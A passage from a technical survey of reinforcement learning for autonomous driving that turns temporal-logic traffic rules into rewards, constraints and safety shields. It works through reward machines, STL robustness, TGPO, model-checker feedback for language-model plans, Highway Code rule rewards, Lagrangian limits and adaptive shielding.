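| $u_3$ | Rule broken | Nothing |

At each step, a labelling function takes the latest state, action and next state and returns the propositions that are true. The automaton then moves to a new state or stays where it is, and outputs a reward. Toro Icarte and Klassen call an automaton that outputs rewards a reward machine. In the formal definition in *Counting Reward Automata* (2023), each state of the machine has its own reward function, so the same movement of the car can earn different rewards depending on the machine's state. For example, entering the junction is a violation in $u_0$ but harmless in $u_1$.

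The policy receives the automaton's state along with the traffic scene. This state is the extra bit of memory that the stop sign required, and the translation supplies it without anyone having to design it. In *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) count this as a main advantage of LTL, because extending the state by hand is laborious and takes expertise.

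Suppose the machine pays 1 for reaching $u_2$ and nothing otherwise. That reward is faithful to the rule, but an untrained policy will rarely stop at the line and then cross, so most of its early drives earn zero and teach it nothing. A progress reward helps. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an automatic way to compute one, which treats the machine itself as a small decision problem and finds the value $V(u)$ of each of its states. With a discount of 0.9 per step, $V(u_1)=1$, because one more move earns the reward, and $V(u_0)=0.9$. The two final states are worth 0. The learner then receives

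$$r'=r+\gamma V(u')-V(u),$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are the automaton's states before and after the step.

Running the stop sign now brings an immediate penalty of 0.9. Each step spent in $u_0$ brings a penalty of 0.09 and each step spent waiting in $u_1$ a penalty of 0.1, while the two moves that make progress carry no penalty. The learner therefore avoids a small, steady penalty by making progress. Over a whole drive, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-V(u_0)$, so every drive's return falls by the same 0.9 and the ranking of policies does not change. However, the added terms track progress through the rule but not along the road, because the automaton stays in $u_0$ whether the car is 100 m from the line or 2 m from it.

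The machine also lets the learner reuse experience. If the car stops properly and then crosses, the learner can take the recorded crossing and compute the reward the machine would have given if it had still been in $u_0$. The crossing would then count as a violation, so the learner gets an example of one without anyone having run a stop sign. Toro Icarte and Klassen call this counterfactual reasoning. It works because the car's physical motion does not depend on the machine's state, although in real traffic other drivers might have reacted differently to a car that didn't stop.

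For rules about endless behaviour, such as "visit both depots again and again", the automaton needs a more complex test of success. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Kantaros and Wang (2024) use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has pairs of state sets. A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. Rewards based on this test are also sparse, and they warn that adding rewards for hand-picked sub-tasks can lead to a worse policy for the original task. They keep the same reward and change how the robot explores. Their algorithm counts the fewest moves from each automaton state to success (two from $u_0$ and one from $u_1$), and when it explores, it sometimes picks the action most likely to reduce that count.

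The paper's basic setting has finitely many states and assumes that the propositions true at each location never change. At a pedestrian crossing they change all the time, but according to the paper, probabilistic labels can relax this assumption. For LTL in general, no reward comes with a guarantee from finite experience without further assumptions about the environment.

### Robustness as the reward

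STL already gives each trajectory a number, its robustness, so the simplest approach is to use that number as the reward. Li, Ma and Belta look for the policy that maximizes the expected robustness, $\mathbb E_\pi[\rho(\tau,\varphi)]$, where $\tau$ is a whole trajectory. Their logic is closely related to STL but has no time limits in seconds. In their example, a quantity $s$ must at some point lie between 5 and 10, and it takes the values 11, 6 and 7. The margins are −1, 1 and 2, so the robustness is 2, the largest of these. Both 6 and 7 satisfy the formula, but 7 scores higher because it is closer to the middle of the range.

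Favoring larger margins is useful when it keeps a car well within a rule, but it can also lead the learner to select a policy that sometimes breaks the rule. Suppose one policy leaves 10 m more than the safe gap on nine drives out of ten and falls 5 m short on the tenth, while another always leaves 2 m extra. Their expected robustness is 8.5 m and 2 m, so the learner selects the first policy. Capping the robustness at 2 m reverses the ranking, to 1.3 m against 2 m, but someone has to choose the cap.

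As in the stop sign example, a policy trained this way needs to know what happened earlier. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, give the example of a robot that must reach region A and then region B. In traffic, the policy needs one timer for a rule that a car must stand still for 3 seconds and another for a rule that it must restore a safe gap within 3 seconds. Even "always keep a safe distance" requires memory when its robustness is the reward, because the final score depends on the lowest margin so far. Earlier methods stored part of the recent trajectory or a set of flags alongside the current state. According to Meng and colleagues, those methods handle formulas with at most two layers of temporal operators.

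Another difficulty is that robustness is defined as a minimum, so it depends only on the worst moment of a drive. In the car-following example from the first section, the four margins were 4.6, 1.6, −1.4 and 0.6 m, and the robustness was −1.4 m. The score stays the same if the car improves the second margin to 3 m, or if it lets the fourth drop to −1.3 m, which is a second violation. A drive of several minutes may therefore teach the policy about only a fraction of a second.

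Li, Ma and Belta smooth the minimum so that every moment has some influence:

$$\min(x_1,\dots,x_n)\approx-\frac1\beta\log\sum_i e^{-\beta x_i}.$$

With $\beta=1$ per metre, the smoothed robustness of the drive is −1.57 m. The third snapshot now accounts for 84% of this value's sensitivity to small changes, the fourth for 11%, the second for 4% and the first for 0.2%. A larger $\beta$ brings the value closer to the true minimum and concentrates the feedback on the worst moment again. The error for a single minimum over $n$ terms is at most $\log n/\beta$.

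For some values of $\beta$, the smoothing changes which policy is best, although the paper states that it does not. For example, a drive with a margin of 0.1 m at all four snapshots obeys the rule, and a drive with 10 m at three snapshots and −0.1 m at the fourth breaks it. With $\beta=1$, their smoothed scores are −1.29 and −0.10, so the drive that breaks the rule scores higher. A much larger $\beta$ corrects the ranking. Someone who adopts smoothed robustness to avoid tuning weights therefore still has to tune $\beta$.

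### Longer tasks

Meng and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of long tasks to STL leaving the timing open. "Reach A and reach B, both within 160 steps" does not set the order or the times. Fixing the times, for example A at step 35 and B at step 120, turns the task into two ordinary goals with deadlines.

Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization (TGPO) splits an STL formula into goals to reach, goals to hold for a period, and things to avoid. It then proposes a schedule of times for the goals. The policy receives this schedule as an input, along with a clock, a count of completed goals and flags that record any violations. A critic, which is a network that estimates the return, learns to predict which schedules will work. TGPO uses the critic to propose better schedules, but keeps some random ones because the critic is unreliable early in training. Without the random schedules, the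 success rate on the simplest robot fell from 80% to 54%.

The team tested the method in five simulated environments, none involving driving, with ten tasks each and seven training runs per task. On a simple moving point, TGPO succeeded in 87.5% of cases, only slightly more than the best earlier method's 84.1%. The gap was larger for machines that are harder to control. TGPO reached 86.5% with a simulated quadrotor and 61.6% with a four-legged robot, where most of the other methods stayed below 10%. The comparison also favored the other methods, which each had ten attempts per starting position and kept the best, while TGPO had one.

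The most useful experiment for the present question removed parts of the reward, again on the moving point.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness only | 11.7% |
| Robustness and a penalty for entering forbidden regions | 46.9% |
| The same, plus a bonus for each completed goal | 49.8% |
| Robustness, the penalty and distance to the current goal | 84.6% |
| Full method | 89.0% |

Memory mattered as much. When the reward consisted of robustness, the penalty and the distance term, removing the flags lowered the success rate from 84.6% to 47.5%, and removing the clock as well lowered it to 11.4%.

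These results support computing the reward from the formula's structure, but they weaken the claim that a specification frees designers from choosing weights. The full reward weights distance by 0.5, each completed goal by 20 and finishing by 20. The penalty for violations is also hand-picked, which the approach was meant to avoid. It is 3 for most of the robots, 3.5 for a wheeled robot and 1.5 for the four-legged one.

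TGPO also leaves out formulas with "or" and formulas of the form "always, eventually", though Meng and colleagues sketch how to add them. Traffic rules often use both. "If there is a stop sign, stop" is logically an "or", and "whenever the gap is too short, restore it by the next snapshot" is an "eventually" inside an "always".

### Ranking a language model's plans with a model checker

Pretraining gives a model some knowledge of driving, so rule feedback can start from behaviour that is partly right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to Llama2-7B, a language model that generates text and does not control a vehicle.

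They asked the model for the steps of a manoeuvre, such as turning right at a traffic light, and then to rephrase them in a fixed vocabulary of observations ("car from left", "pedestrian at right") and actions ("stop", "turn right"). A program turned the steps into an automaton that acts as a controller. People built a second automaton that described how the traffic scene can change. A model checker, a program that searches every possible sequence of states, combined the two automata and tested the result against 15 traffic rules written in LTL. When a controller failed a rule, the checker returned a sequence of events that broke it.

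One of those sequences involves the original model's plan for a right turn, which was to wait for green, check for a car from the left, check for a pedestrian on the right, and turn. The checker found that the light could change and a car could arrive from the left while the controller was checking for the pedestrian. The controller would turn anyway, because it did not check the left again. After fine-tuning, the model wrote a plan that made both checks in one step and satisfied every rule. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues argue that a human reviewer could hardly have caught the original mistake.

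For training, they sampled several answers to each question and compared them in pairs, preferring the one that met more rules. Five answers to a question give up to ten pairs, and they collected about 3,000 in all. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. It increases

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

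where $y_w$ is the better answer to question $x$, $y_l$ is the worse one, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The share of specifications that the controllers met rose from 60% to above 90%, and it also rose for tasks outside the training set. When the team ran controllers in the CARLA driving simulator, all five of the rules they reported were satisfied more often after fine-tuning.

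A controller can satisfy the rules and still drive badly. One of the published examples is $\mathsf G(\text{pedestrian}\Rightarrow\mathsf F\,\text{stop})$, meaning that whenever there is a pedestrian, the car eventually stops. A car that hits the pedestrian and stops a kilometre later satisfies it. A controller that does nothing except stop satisfies all five published examples. Counting satisfied rules also gives them equal weight, so an answer that fails one rule about pedestrians ranks above an answer that fails two minor ones. The checker's verdict also covers only the traffic that the automaton describes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* acknowledges in its supplement that the guarantees lapse if the automaton leaves something out.

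### Three Highway Code checks as a reward

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) applies rule feedback to a model that outputs driving commands. The model is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and text and produces actions. Its inputs are a front camera image, the car's speed and other readings as text, and an instruction such as "turn left". It outputs a throttle value between 0 and 1, a steering value between −1 and 1, and a written explanation.

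The team first trained the driving policy on about 20,000 images to imitate an automated driver in the CARLA simulator. The second stage used three checks based on the UK Highway Code.

The check for Rule 125 derives separate speed limits from the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility, and requires the car to stay below the lowest. The check for Rule 126 sets the required following distance by multiplying a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle. If the base is 30 m, fog has a factor of 1.5 and a wet road a factor of 2 (invented numbers), the required distance is 60 m. Multiplying by both factors would give 90 m, but the check does not account for fog and a wet road making each other worse. The third check, Rule H, covers giving way at junctions and crossings. The car breaks this rule if it should yield but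 its action does not start to slow it down.

These checks use first-order logic, which has no temporal operators. Each check covers a single short step, so the reward doesn't depend on earlier steps or on the worst instant of a whole drive. For the same reason, it cannot express the rule that a car must stand still for 3 seconds at a stop sign.

In each update, the program takes the model's predicted action for a recorded image and samples four variations around it. A second, frozen vision-language model has already extracted predicates from the image, such as "wet road" or "pedestrian crossing". Its mistakes directly affect the reward. For each candidate action, a kinematic bicycle model projects the car's motion a short time ahead. This model merges each pair of wheels into one and computes the turning rate as $(v/\ell)\tan\delta$, from the speed $v$, the wheelbase $\ell$ and the steering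 angle $\delta$. The program then applies the three checks to the projected state. The driving model can therefore learn that an action is bad without the car executing it, which is an advantage when learning in traffic.

Each active rule scores $+1$ if the candidate satisfies it and $-1$ if it does not, and rules that don't apply to the scene are left out. With $n$ active rules, of which the candidate satisfies $n_{\text{pass}}$, the reward is

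$$R=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{r}s_r+0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n}}_{\text{rules}}-\underbrace{\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2}_{\text{imitation}},$$

where $a$ is the candidate and $a^*$ is the action that the automated driver took.

When all three rules are active, a candidate that satisfies all of them scores $1+0.05=1.05$ before the imitation penalty. A candidate that breaks one scores $\tfrac13+0.05\cdot\tfrac23\approx0.37$. Because the formula doesn't prioritize any rule over another, failing to yield to a pedestrian lowers the score by the same amount as following too closely, about 0.68.

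The penalty for a violation also depends on what else is in the scene. The rule part of the reward simplifies to $2.05\,n_{\text{pass}}/n-1$, so each violation lowers the reward by $2.05/n$ when $n$ rules are active. The penalty for failing to yield is 2.05 when no other rule is active and a third of that when all three are, even though a car ahead doesn't make it any safer to ignore a pedestrian.

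The imitation penalty can also outweigh a rule. Suppose all three rules are active and the automated driver used a throttle of 0.9 when it should have yielded with a throttle of 0. With identical steering, the lawful action scores $1.05-0.81=0.24$, which is less than the 0.37 for copying the violation.

The updates are group-relative, so the learner compares each candidate with the others for the same image and does not need a network to estimate values. If three candidates satisfy every rule and one breaks a rule, their scores without the imitation part are 1.05 for each of the three and 0.37 for the other, with a mean of 0.88. Dr. GRPO, a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the mean from each score to get advantages of $+0.17$ for the three and $-0.51$ for the other. Training then makes the first three actions more likely and the last one less likely, with a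 limit on the change per update. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives $+0.58$ and $-1.73$. In this example, that division makes the advantages independent of the number of active rules, whereas they still depend on it in Dr. GRPO. A third variant, GDPO, normalizes the rule and imitation parts separately.

Dagda and colleagues tested the result on about 3,600 held-out simulator images, which they selected so that each rule would apply often enough. The table shows each rule's average score over the images where it applied, from −1 (always broken) to +1 (always satisfied).

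| | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Yielding score | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The overall pass rates of the three variants differ by less than their standard deviation of 0.5 points. The imitating policy never yielded when it should have in any tested image (first column), yet its overall pass rate was 92.9%. The yielding rule rarely applies, so the overall pass rate is a poor measure of whether a policy follows it.

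The results on icy roads are the best evidence for the approach. The imitating policy met the speed rule there in only 43.6% of cases, and all three variants raised this to 100%. Dagda and colleagues explain that the demonstrations did not always obey the rules, so imitating the same driver further would not have helped. However, the bicycle model omits tyre slip, the main danger on ice, so a projected speed may pass the check even though the car could not reach it on real ice.

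Following distance barely improved. The paper attributes this to the complexity of the interaction with other vehicles. The projection may also be a cause, because over half a second a car braking at 4 m/s² travels only 0.5 m less than one that keeps its speed. Unless the gap is already within half a metre of the threshold, all four candidates get the same verdict on Rule 126, so a method that compares candidates with each other learns nothing from the rule. Robustness would help here because it would reward the candidate that widens the gap even when all four are still too close.

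The rules' share of the gain is also hard to determine. The second stage penalized departures from the automated driver's actions, and the average throttle error fell from 47% to 19%, so the first stage had left the policy a poor imitator. Dagda and colleagues removed one rule at a time from the reward but did not report a run with the imitation penalty alone. Yielding violations rose from 0% to 6.1% when they removed the yielding rule, but also rose to 5.4% when they removed the speed rule instead and to 4.4% when they removed the following-distance rule. This suggests that the policy did not learn to yield mainly from the yielding rule, contrary to their conclusion that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour.

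In the offline evaluation, the policy predicted five steps of actions for each recorded scene and was graded with the same kind of check used to train it. The lack of a closed-loop test matters because the policy gets no reward for reaching its destination. During straight driving, the Dr. GRPO variant braked in 38.7% of cases, against about 30% for the other two variants, and accelerated in 4%, against about 10%. A closed-loop test, which the team names as future work, might show whether it drives carefully or holds up traffic.

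The study is not online in any of the four senses defined in the first section, because the policy gathered no new driving data. Using the method in service would also require a source of expert actions, since the imitation penalty needs one for every image and a car driving itself has no expert to copy.

### A price or a limit

A more basic objection to every method so far is that a policy will violate the specification if it gains enough reward elsewhere to outweigh the penalty. Voloshin and colleagues distinguish required objectives from merely desirable ones, and argue that adding them together erases the difference.

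In one example, a computer sends a packet by one of two routes. On the first, a hacker always reads the packet and passes it on. On the second, a hacker steals it with probability $p$, and otherwise it arrives unread. The task is to maximize the chance that the packet arrives unread, so the second route is right. Let $R$ be the recurring cost after the packet arrives and $S$ the cost after a theft. The average cost is $R$ for the first route and $pS+(1-p)R$ for the second, so the second has the lower average cost only if the designer makes arrival more costly than theft ($R>S$). This problem arises because an average over an endless future ignores the one-time cost of eavesdropping. It would be less severe with discounted rewards.

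Voloshin and colleagues instead find the policies with the highest probability of satisfying the LTL formula, and only then choose among them to minimize a quantity such as time or fuel. No saving in time or fuel can therefore justify a higher probability of violation. The drawback of this strict order is that it would accept an hour's wait at a junction to raise the probability of satisfaction from 0.9999 to 0.99991. Their algorithm also needs a simulator that it can query from any state and a known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition.

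Constrained optimization is less strict. The designer sets a limit $d$ on the expected number of violations and asks for the best return within it:

$$\max_\pi\;J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ the expected number of violations. A Lagrangian method gives each violation a price $\lambda$ and adjusts that price during training. The policy maximizes $J_R-\lambda J_C$, and after each round

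$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

with a step size $\eta$. If the policy breaks the rule too often, the price rises. If it stays below the limit, the price falls. Meng and colleagues cite work by Ikemoto and Ushio (2022) that combines this technique with STL constraints.

The left turn from the first section shows what the designer gains. Going at once was worth about 0.587 before any collision penalty and led to a collision in 2% of cases, while waiting was worth 0.358 and was safe. If the limit is one collision per 1,000 turns ($d=0.001$) and $\eta=100$, the penalty $\lambda$ rises by 1.9 per round while the policy goes at once. After seven rounds it is 13.3, which is above the break-even penalty of about 11.4, and the policy starts to wait. The designer didn't have to guess this penalty, which has no meaning outside the model. They only had to set a collision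 limit, which a regulator can debate, though a regulator would surely demand far fewer than one collision per 1,000 turns.

While the car waits, there are no collisions, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 per round, and after 19 rounds going at once looks worthwhile again. The policy goes for one round, $\lambda$ jumps back to 13.3, and the cycle repeats. The average over each 20-round cycle is exactly one collision per 1,000 turns, the limit the designer set. But in the round when the policy goes, the collision rate is 20 times that limit, and nothing in the method stops the car from pulling out.

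## The case for using the specification as a limit on actions

A penalty or a limit on average violations takes effect only after the policy has broken a rule, so a vehicle that relied on either would have to break safety rules in traffic to learn to follow them. People who want a vehicle to keep learning on the road therefore argue that it must check each action against the specification before taking it. A shield performs this check, so the policy explores only among the actions that pass.

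In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield from a temporal logic specification before training starts and keep it active during and after training. The shield enforces critical rules, such as never running a red light, so the reward covers only preferences, such as arriving quickly and driving smoothly. In the left-turn example, nobody would have to decide how many completed turns outweigh a collision.

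### Building a shield

This kind of shield can enforce only a safety specification, meaning a requirement whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "Always keep a safe distance" is a safety specification, but "eventually clear the junction" is not. A shield can therefore stop a car from running a stop sign but cannot make it set off again. The stop rule from the first section is a safety specification only in its repaired form, and a car can satisfy that form by never entering the junction.

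The construction combines two automata. The specification automaton reads an observation $l$ and an action $a$ at each step, and enters an error state when the rule is broken. The other automaton models the environment by describing which observations can follow which actions. It can be coarse, but it must include every possible behavior of real traffic that matters to the rule. For car following, an observation could be the gap and the two cars' speeds, all rounded, and the model would limit how much each can change in half a second.

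Each pair of automaton states is a position $g$ in a game between the environment and the car. In each round, the environment supplies the least favourable observation that the model permits, and the car answers with an action, which leads to the position $\delta(g,l,a)$. The solution starts from the set $W_0$ of all positions in which the rule is intact and removes those from which the car could be forced out:

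$$W_{i+1}=\{\,g\in W_i:\ \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a)\in W_i\,\}.$$

When a round removes nothing, the remaining set $W$ is the winning region, from which the car can keep to the rule forever. The shield allows exactly the actions that stay in it:

$$A(g,l)=\{\,a:\ \delta(g,l,a)\in W\,\}.$$

The repeated removal makes the shield act early enough. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. If the car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, so the procedure removes every state in which the car is moving at that speed less than 50 m from the edge, even though it hasn't gone over yet. A check covering only the next half second would intervene about 10 m from the edge, too late to stop the car.

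Their main example is a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds while up to 2 litres per second flow in. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before it closes. The combined game has 602 positions, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

### One step of car following

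In the car-following example from the first section, both cars travel at 20 m/s and the required gap is about 40.4 m. Suppose the actual gap is 42 m, the policy acts every 0.5 s, and in the model the lead car holds its speed. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², one step would bring the car to 21 m/s and reduce the gap to 41.75 m. The required gap at the new speeds would be 46.25 m, so the shield blocks the action. Holding speed would keep the gap at 42 m, above the required 40.4 m, so the shield allows it.

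Which actions the shield allows depends on both the model and the rule. If the lead car may brake at up to 8 m/s², it could slow to 16 m/s within the step. Holding speed would then leave a gap of 41 m, but the rule requires about 49.4 m, so the shield would require braking. If the rule is only "never hit the car ahead", even accelerating for one step is acceptable, because the RSS distance of 40.4 m already allows for half a second of acceleration before the following car brakes.

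| Rule | Lead car in the model | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Hold speed | Brake at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the safe distance | Holds its speed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Keep the safe distance | May brake at up to 8 m/s² | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Never hit the lead car | May brake at up to 8 m/s² | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The car in the middle row would be unpleasant to ride in, because it would brake whenever the gap fell below about 50.4 m, even if the lead car did nothing. The bottom row is closer to the intention of RSS, which treats a short gap as a reason to respond and not as an accident.

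### What the correctness proof assumes

The shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. The post-posed version also works with a frozen policy that was trained without a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest letting the policy rank several actions, so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

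The proof of correctness is a short induction. The drive starts in the winning region. For every observation that the model permits, at least one action leads back into the region. The list of safe actions is therefore never empty, and the car never reaches the error state.

This argument assumes that the observations are correct and that the model covers everything traffic can do that affects the rule. If traffic does something outside the model, the car wins the game by definition, but the proof guarantees nothing from then on. The later section on guarantees covers this case.

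The proof does not depend on how the policy learns, which is its main advantage for learning on the road. It holds equally for a good network, a half-trained one, and one that a bad update has just ruined.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the drive so far, the action would risk a violation whatever the policy did next. That environment may not resemble real traffic, so a shield built on a crude model can be minimal in this sense and still block a lot of good driving.

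In their simple driving experiment, a simulated car learned to circle a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, with walls but no other road users. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

Real traffic is much harder to precompute. If the gap has 200 possible values and each speed has 80, following one car involves 1.28 million combinations. A second car with its own gap and speed multiplies that by 16,000.

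### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) surveys 47 methods that guarantee safety during both training and use, and sorts them by how they change the action. Action replacement substitutes a safe action, either from a fail-safe controller or drawn at random from the set of safe actions. Action projection finds the safe action closest to the one the policy chose. Action masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions.

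At the 42 m gap, the three methods can choose very different accelerations. Suppose the policy can request any acceleration from −4 to 2 m/s² and the lead car holds its speed. The highest safe acceleration is then about 0.54 m/s². If the policy requests 2 m/s², a fail-safe controller might brake at 4 m/s², random replacement picks a random value from −4 to 0.54 m/s², and projection picks 0.54 m/s².

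Projection makes the smallest correction, but it puts the car exactly at the limit. After one step at 0.54 m/s², the car is slightly faster than the one ahead and has no spare distance, so it cannot hold its speed on the next step. Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe requests in a row could leave a very small set of safe actions. Small numerical errors also sometimes made the projection problem unsolvable, so projection needs a fallback.

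A common way to set up the projection is with a control barrier function $h$, which is non-negative in safe states. The filter accepts an action only if

$$\dot h(s,a)\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(s)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h$. The car may approach the limit quickly while it is far away, must approach more slowly as it gets closer, and may not cross it. For many vehicle models the condition is linear in the action, so a computer can find the closest safe action quickly. Finding a suitable $h$ is harder, especially when the obstacles move.

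Masking is simple when there are few actions. If the policy assigns probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% to accelerations of 2, 0, −2 and −4 m/s², the mask removes the first and rescales the others to 60%, 30% and 10%. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the full range of actions down to the safe range, but their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre. In the example, this limits the car to accelerations between −2.54 and 0.54 m/s². The mask would therefore remove the hardest braking, which is safe in the model and which the car might need if the model is wrong.

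Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. All three prevented every violation, while the unshielded versions still had some after training converged. Averaged over the algorithms, random replacement earned more reward on the quadrotor task than projection or masking and intervened less often. They recommend replacement for continuous actions, partly because it is easy to implement, and find masking a good choice for discrete ones.

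Neither task involves other road users, so the ranking may not hold for driving. A random safe action might only make a quadrotor wobble, but in a car it could mean braking suddenly in front of a lorry. The survey does include driving applications, including a projection method that Kochdumper and colleagues tested on a physical F1TENTH model racing car.

### Probabilistic shields, computed while driving

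The shields above treat everything the model permits as if it will happen. Near a crowded pavement, where any pedestrian might step out, standing still can be the only action they allow. A probabilistic shield uses a model with probabilities and blocks only the actions that are too risky.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the highest achievable probability $\eta_k(s,a)$ of avoiding a violation for the next $k$ steps if the car takes action $a$ first. They compare it with the best value available in the same state. One way to write the test is

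$$\eta_k(s,a)\;\ge\;\delta\,\max_b\eta_k(s,b).$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.99, waiting at a junction is safe with probability 0.999, and going is safe with probability 0.98. The shield blocks going because its probability of being safe is below the threshold of 0.989. On an icy day, the best action might be safe with a probability of only 0.90. The threshold falls to 0.891, so an action that is safe with probability 0.895 is allowed. A relative threshold always leaves at least one action, but it does not cap the risk. A fixed threshold, such as the 0.99 used by Bouton and colleagues, caps the risk, but no action would meet it on the icy day.

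Even a small risk per decision adds up. If each decision has an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 decisions is 63%. The limited horizon is another weakness, because an action can look safe for $k$ steps and still lead to a state where every option is dangerous.

The main contribution of Könighofer and colleagues is to compute the shield during operation. Their method assumes that the agent makes decisions only at certain points. In their example, a service robot has until the end of a corridor to choose where to go next. As soon as the robot leaves one decision point, the program builds a small model for each action available at the next one. Since other agents keep moving, the program has to cover all the positions they might reach by then. When the robot arrives, the results are ready and the shield blocks the unsafe actions.

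This avoids analysing states that the agent never visits, so the method can handle environments that are large or change over time. However, its computation time has no upper bound, so the agent must be able to wait if the analysis is late. A car might be able to do this when approaching a junction, but not when changing lanes on a motorway. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unlikely to work when every state is a decision point. "Online" here refers to when the program computes the shield, and the policy itself may be frozen.

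### Shields that adapt to measurements

A shield with a fixed model must allow for the worst case of anything its designers do not know, such as how well the brakes work. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that becomes less restrictive as the car measures these quantities. Designers prove the shield safe once, before use, with the unknown quantities left as symbols and bounded by parameters. During operation, only the values of the bounds change, so the car doesn't need a new proof.

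One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. A commanded acceleration $u$ produces an actual acceleration $\theta u+\varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. If $B$ is the strongest braking command, $\underline\theta$ a lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar\varphi$ an upper bound on $\varphi$, full braking slows the train at a rate of at least $\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi$. The shield allows an action only if the distance covered during the next control step plus the braking distance at this minimum rate fits within the remaining track.

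As an example with invented numbers, let $B$ be 8 m/s² and $\bar\varphi$ be zero for a car travelling at 20 m/s. If the known bound $\underline\theta$ is 0.5, the shield must allow 50 m for stopping. If measurements raise the bound to 0.75, the distance it must allow falls to about 33 m.

The measurements are noisy, so every bound has some chance of being wrong. In the simplest case, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $n$ independent measurements of a fixed quantity gives an upper bound that fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$:

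$$\text{bound}=\text{average}+\frac{\sigma z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt n},$$

where $z_\varepsilon$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\sigma=0.5$ m/s² and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the safety margin is about 2.4 m/s² for one measurement and 0.5 m/s² for 25. If the quantity varies along the track, as the slope does, older measurements count for less because the train took them farther away.

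Each new bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designers accept. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its current bounds. A learned policy can choose when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it must make these choices before it receives the measured values, because otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones. The shield also never uses the same measurement in two control cycles.

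The theorem guarantees that the whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the budget. It assumes that the equations of motion and the noise model are correct, and that the system starts in a state that satisfies the proven conditions. The bounds on fixed quantities can only tighten. This may suit a train's brakes, but a road's grip falls when it starts to rain, so a designer would have to model grip as a quantity that can change.

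Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated trains, a robot looking for a bridge at night, and an aircraft avoiding another. The table shows the average return after training, and the average number of crashes during training without a shield.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 110.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
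| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and low noise | 102.7 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on varied tracks, regular slopes and high noise | 94.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot crossing a river | 325.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoidance | 987.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shield allowed a crash, and adaptation recovered much of the return that the fixed shield lost. In the river task, the robot could not learn the task at all with a fixed shield, but with an adaptive one it learned to switch on its lamp and search for the bridge. The absence of crashes is less informative, because the simulators fit the shield's assumptions. In four of the five settings the budget was $10^{-7}$ per episode, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of episodes. Over ten million car journeys with the same budget each, it would no longer rule out a failure.

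### Shields learned from samples

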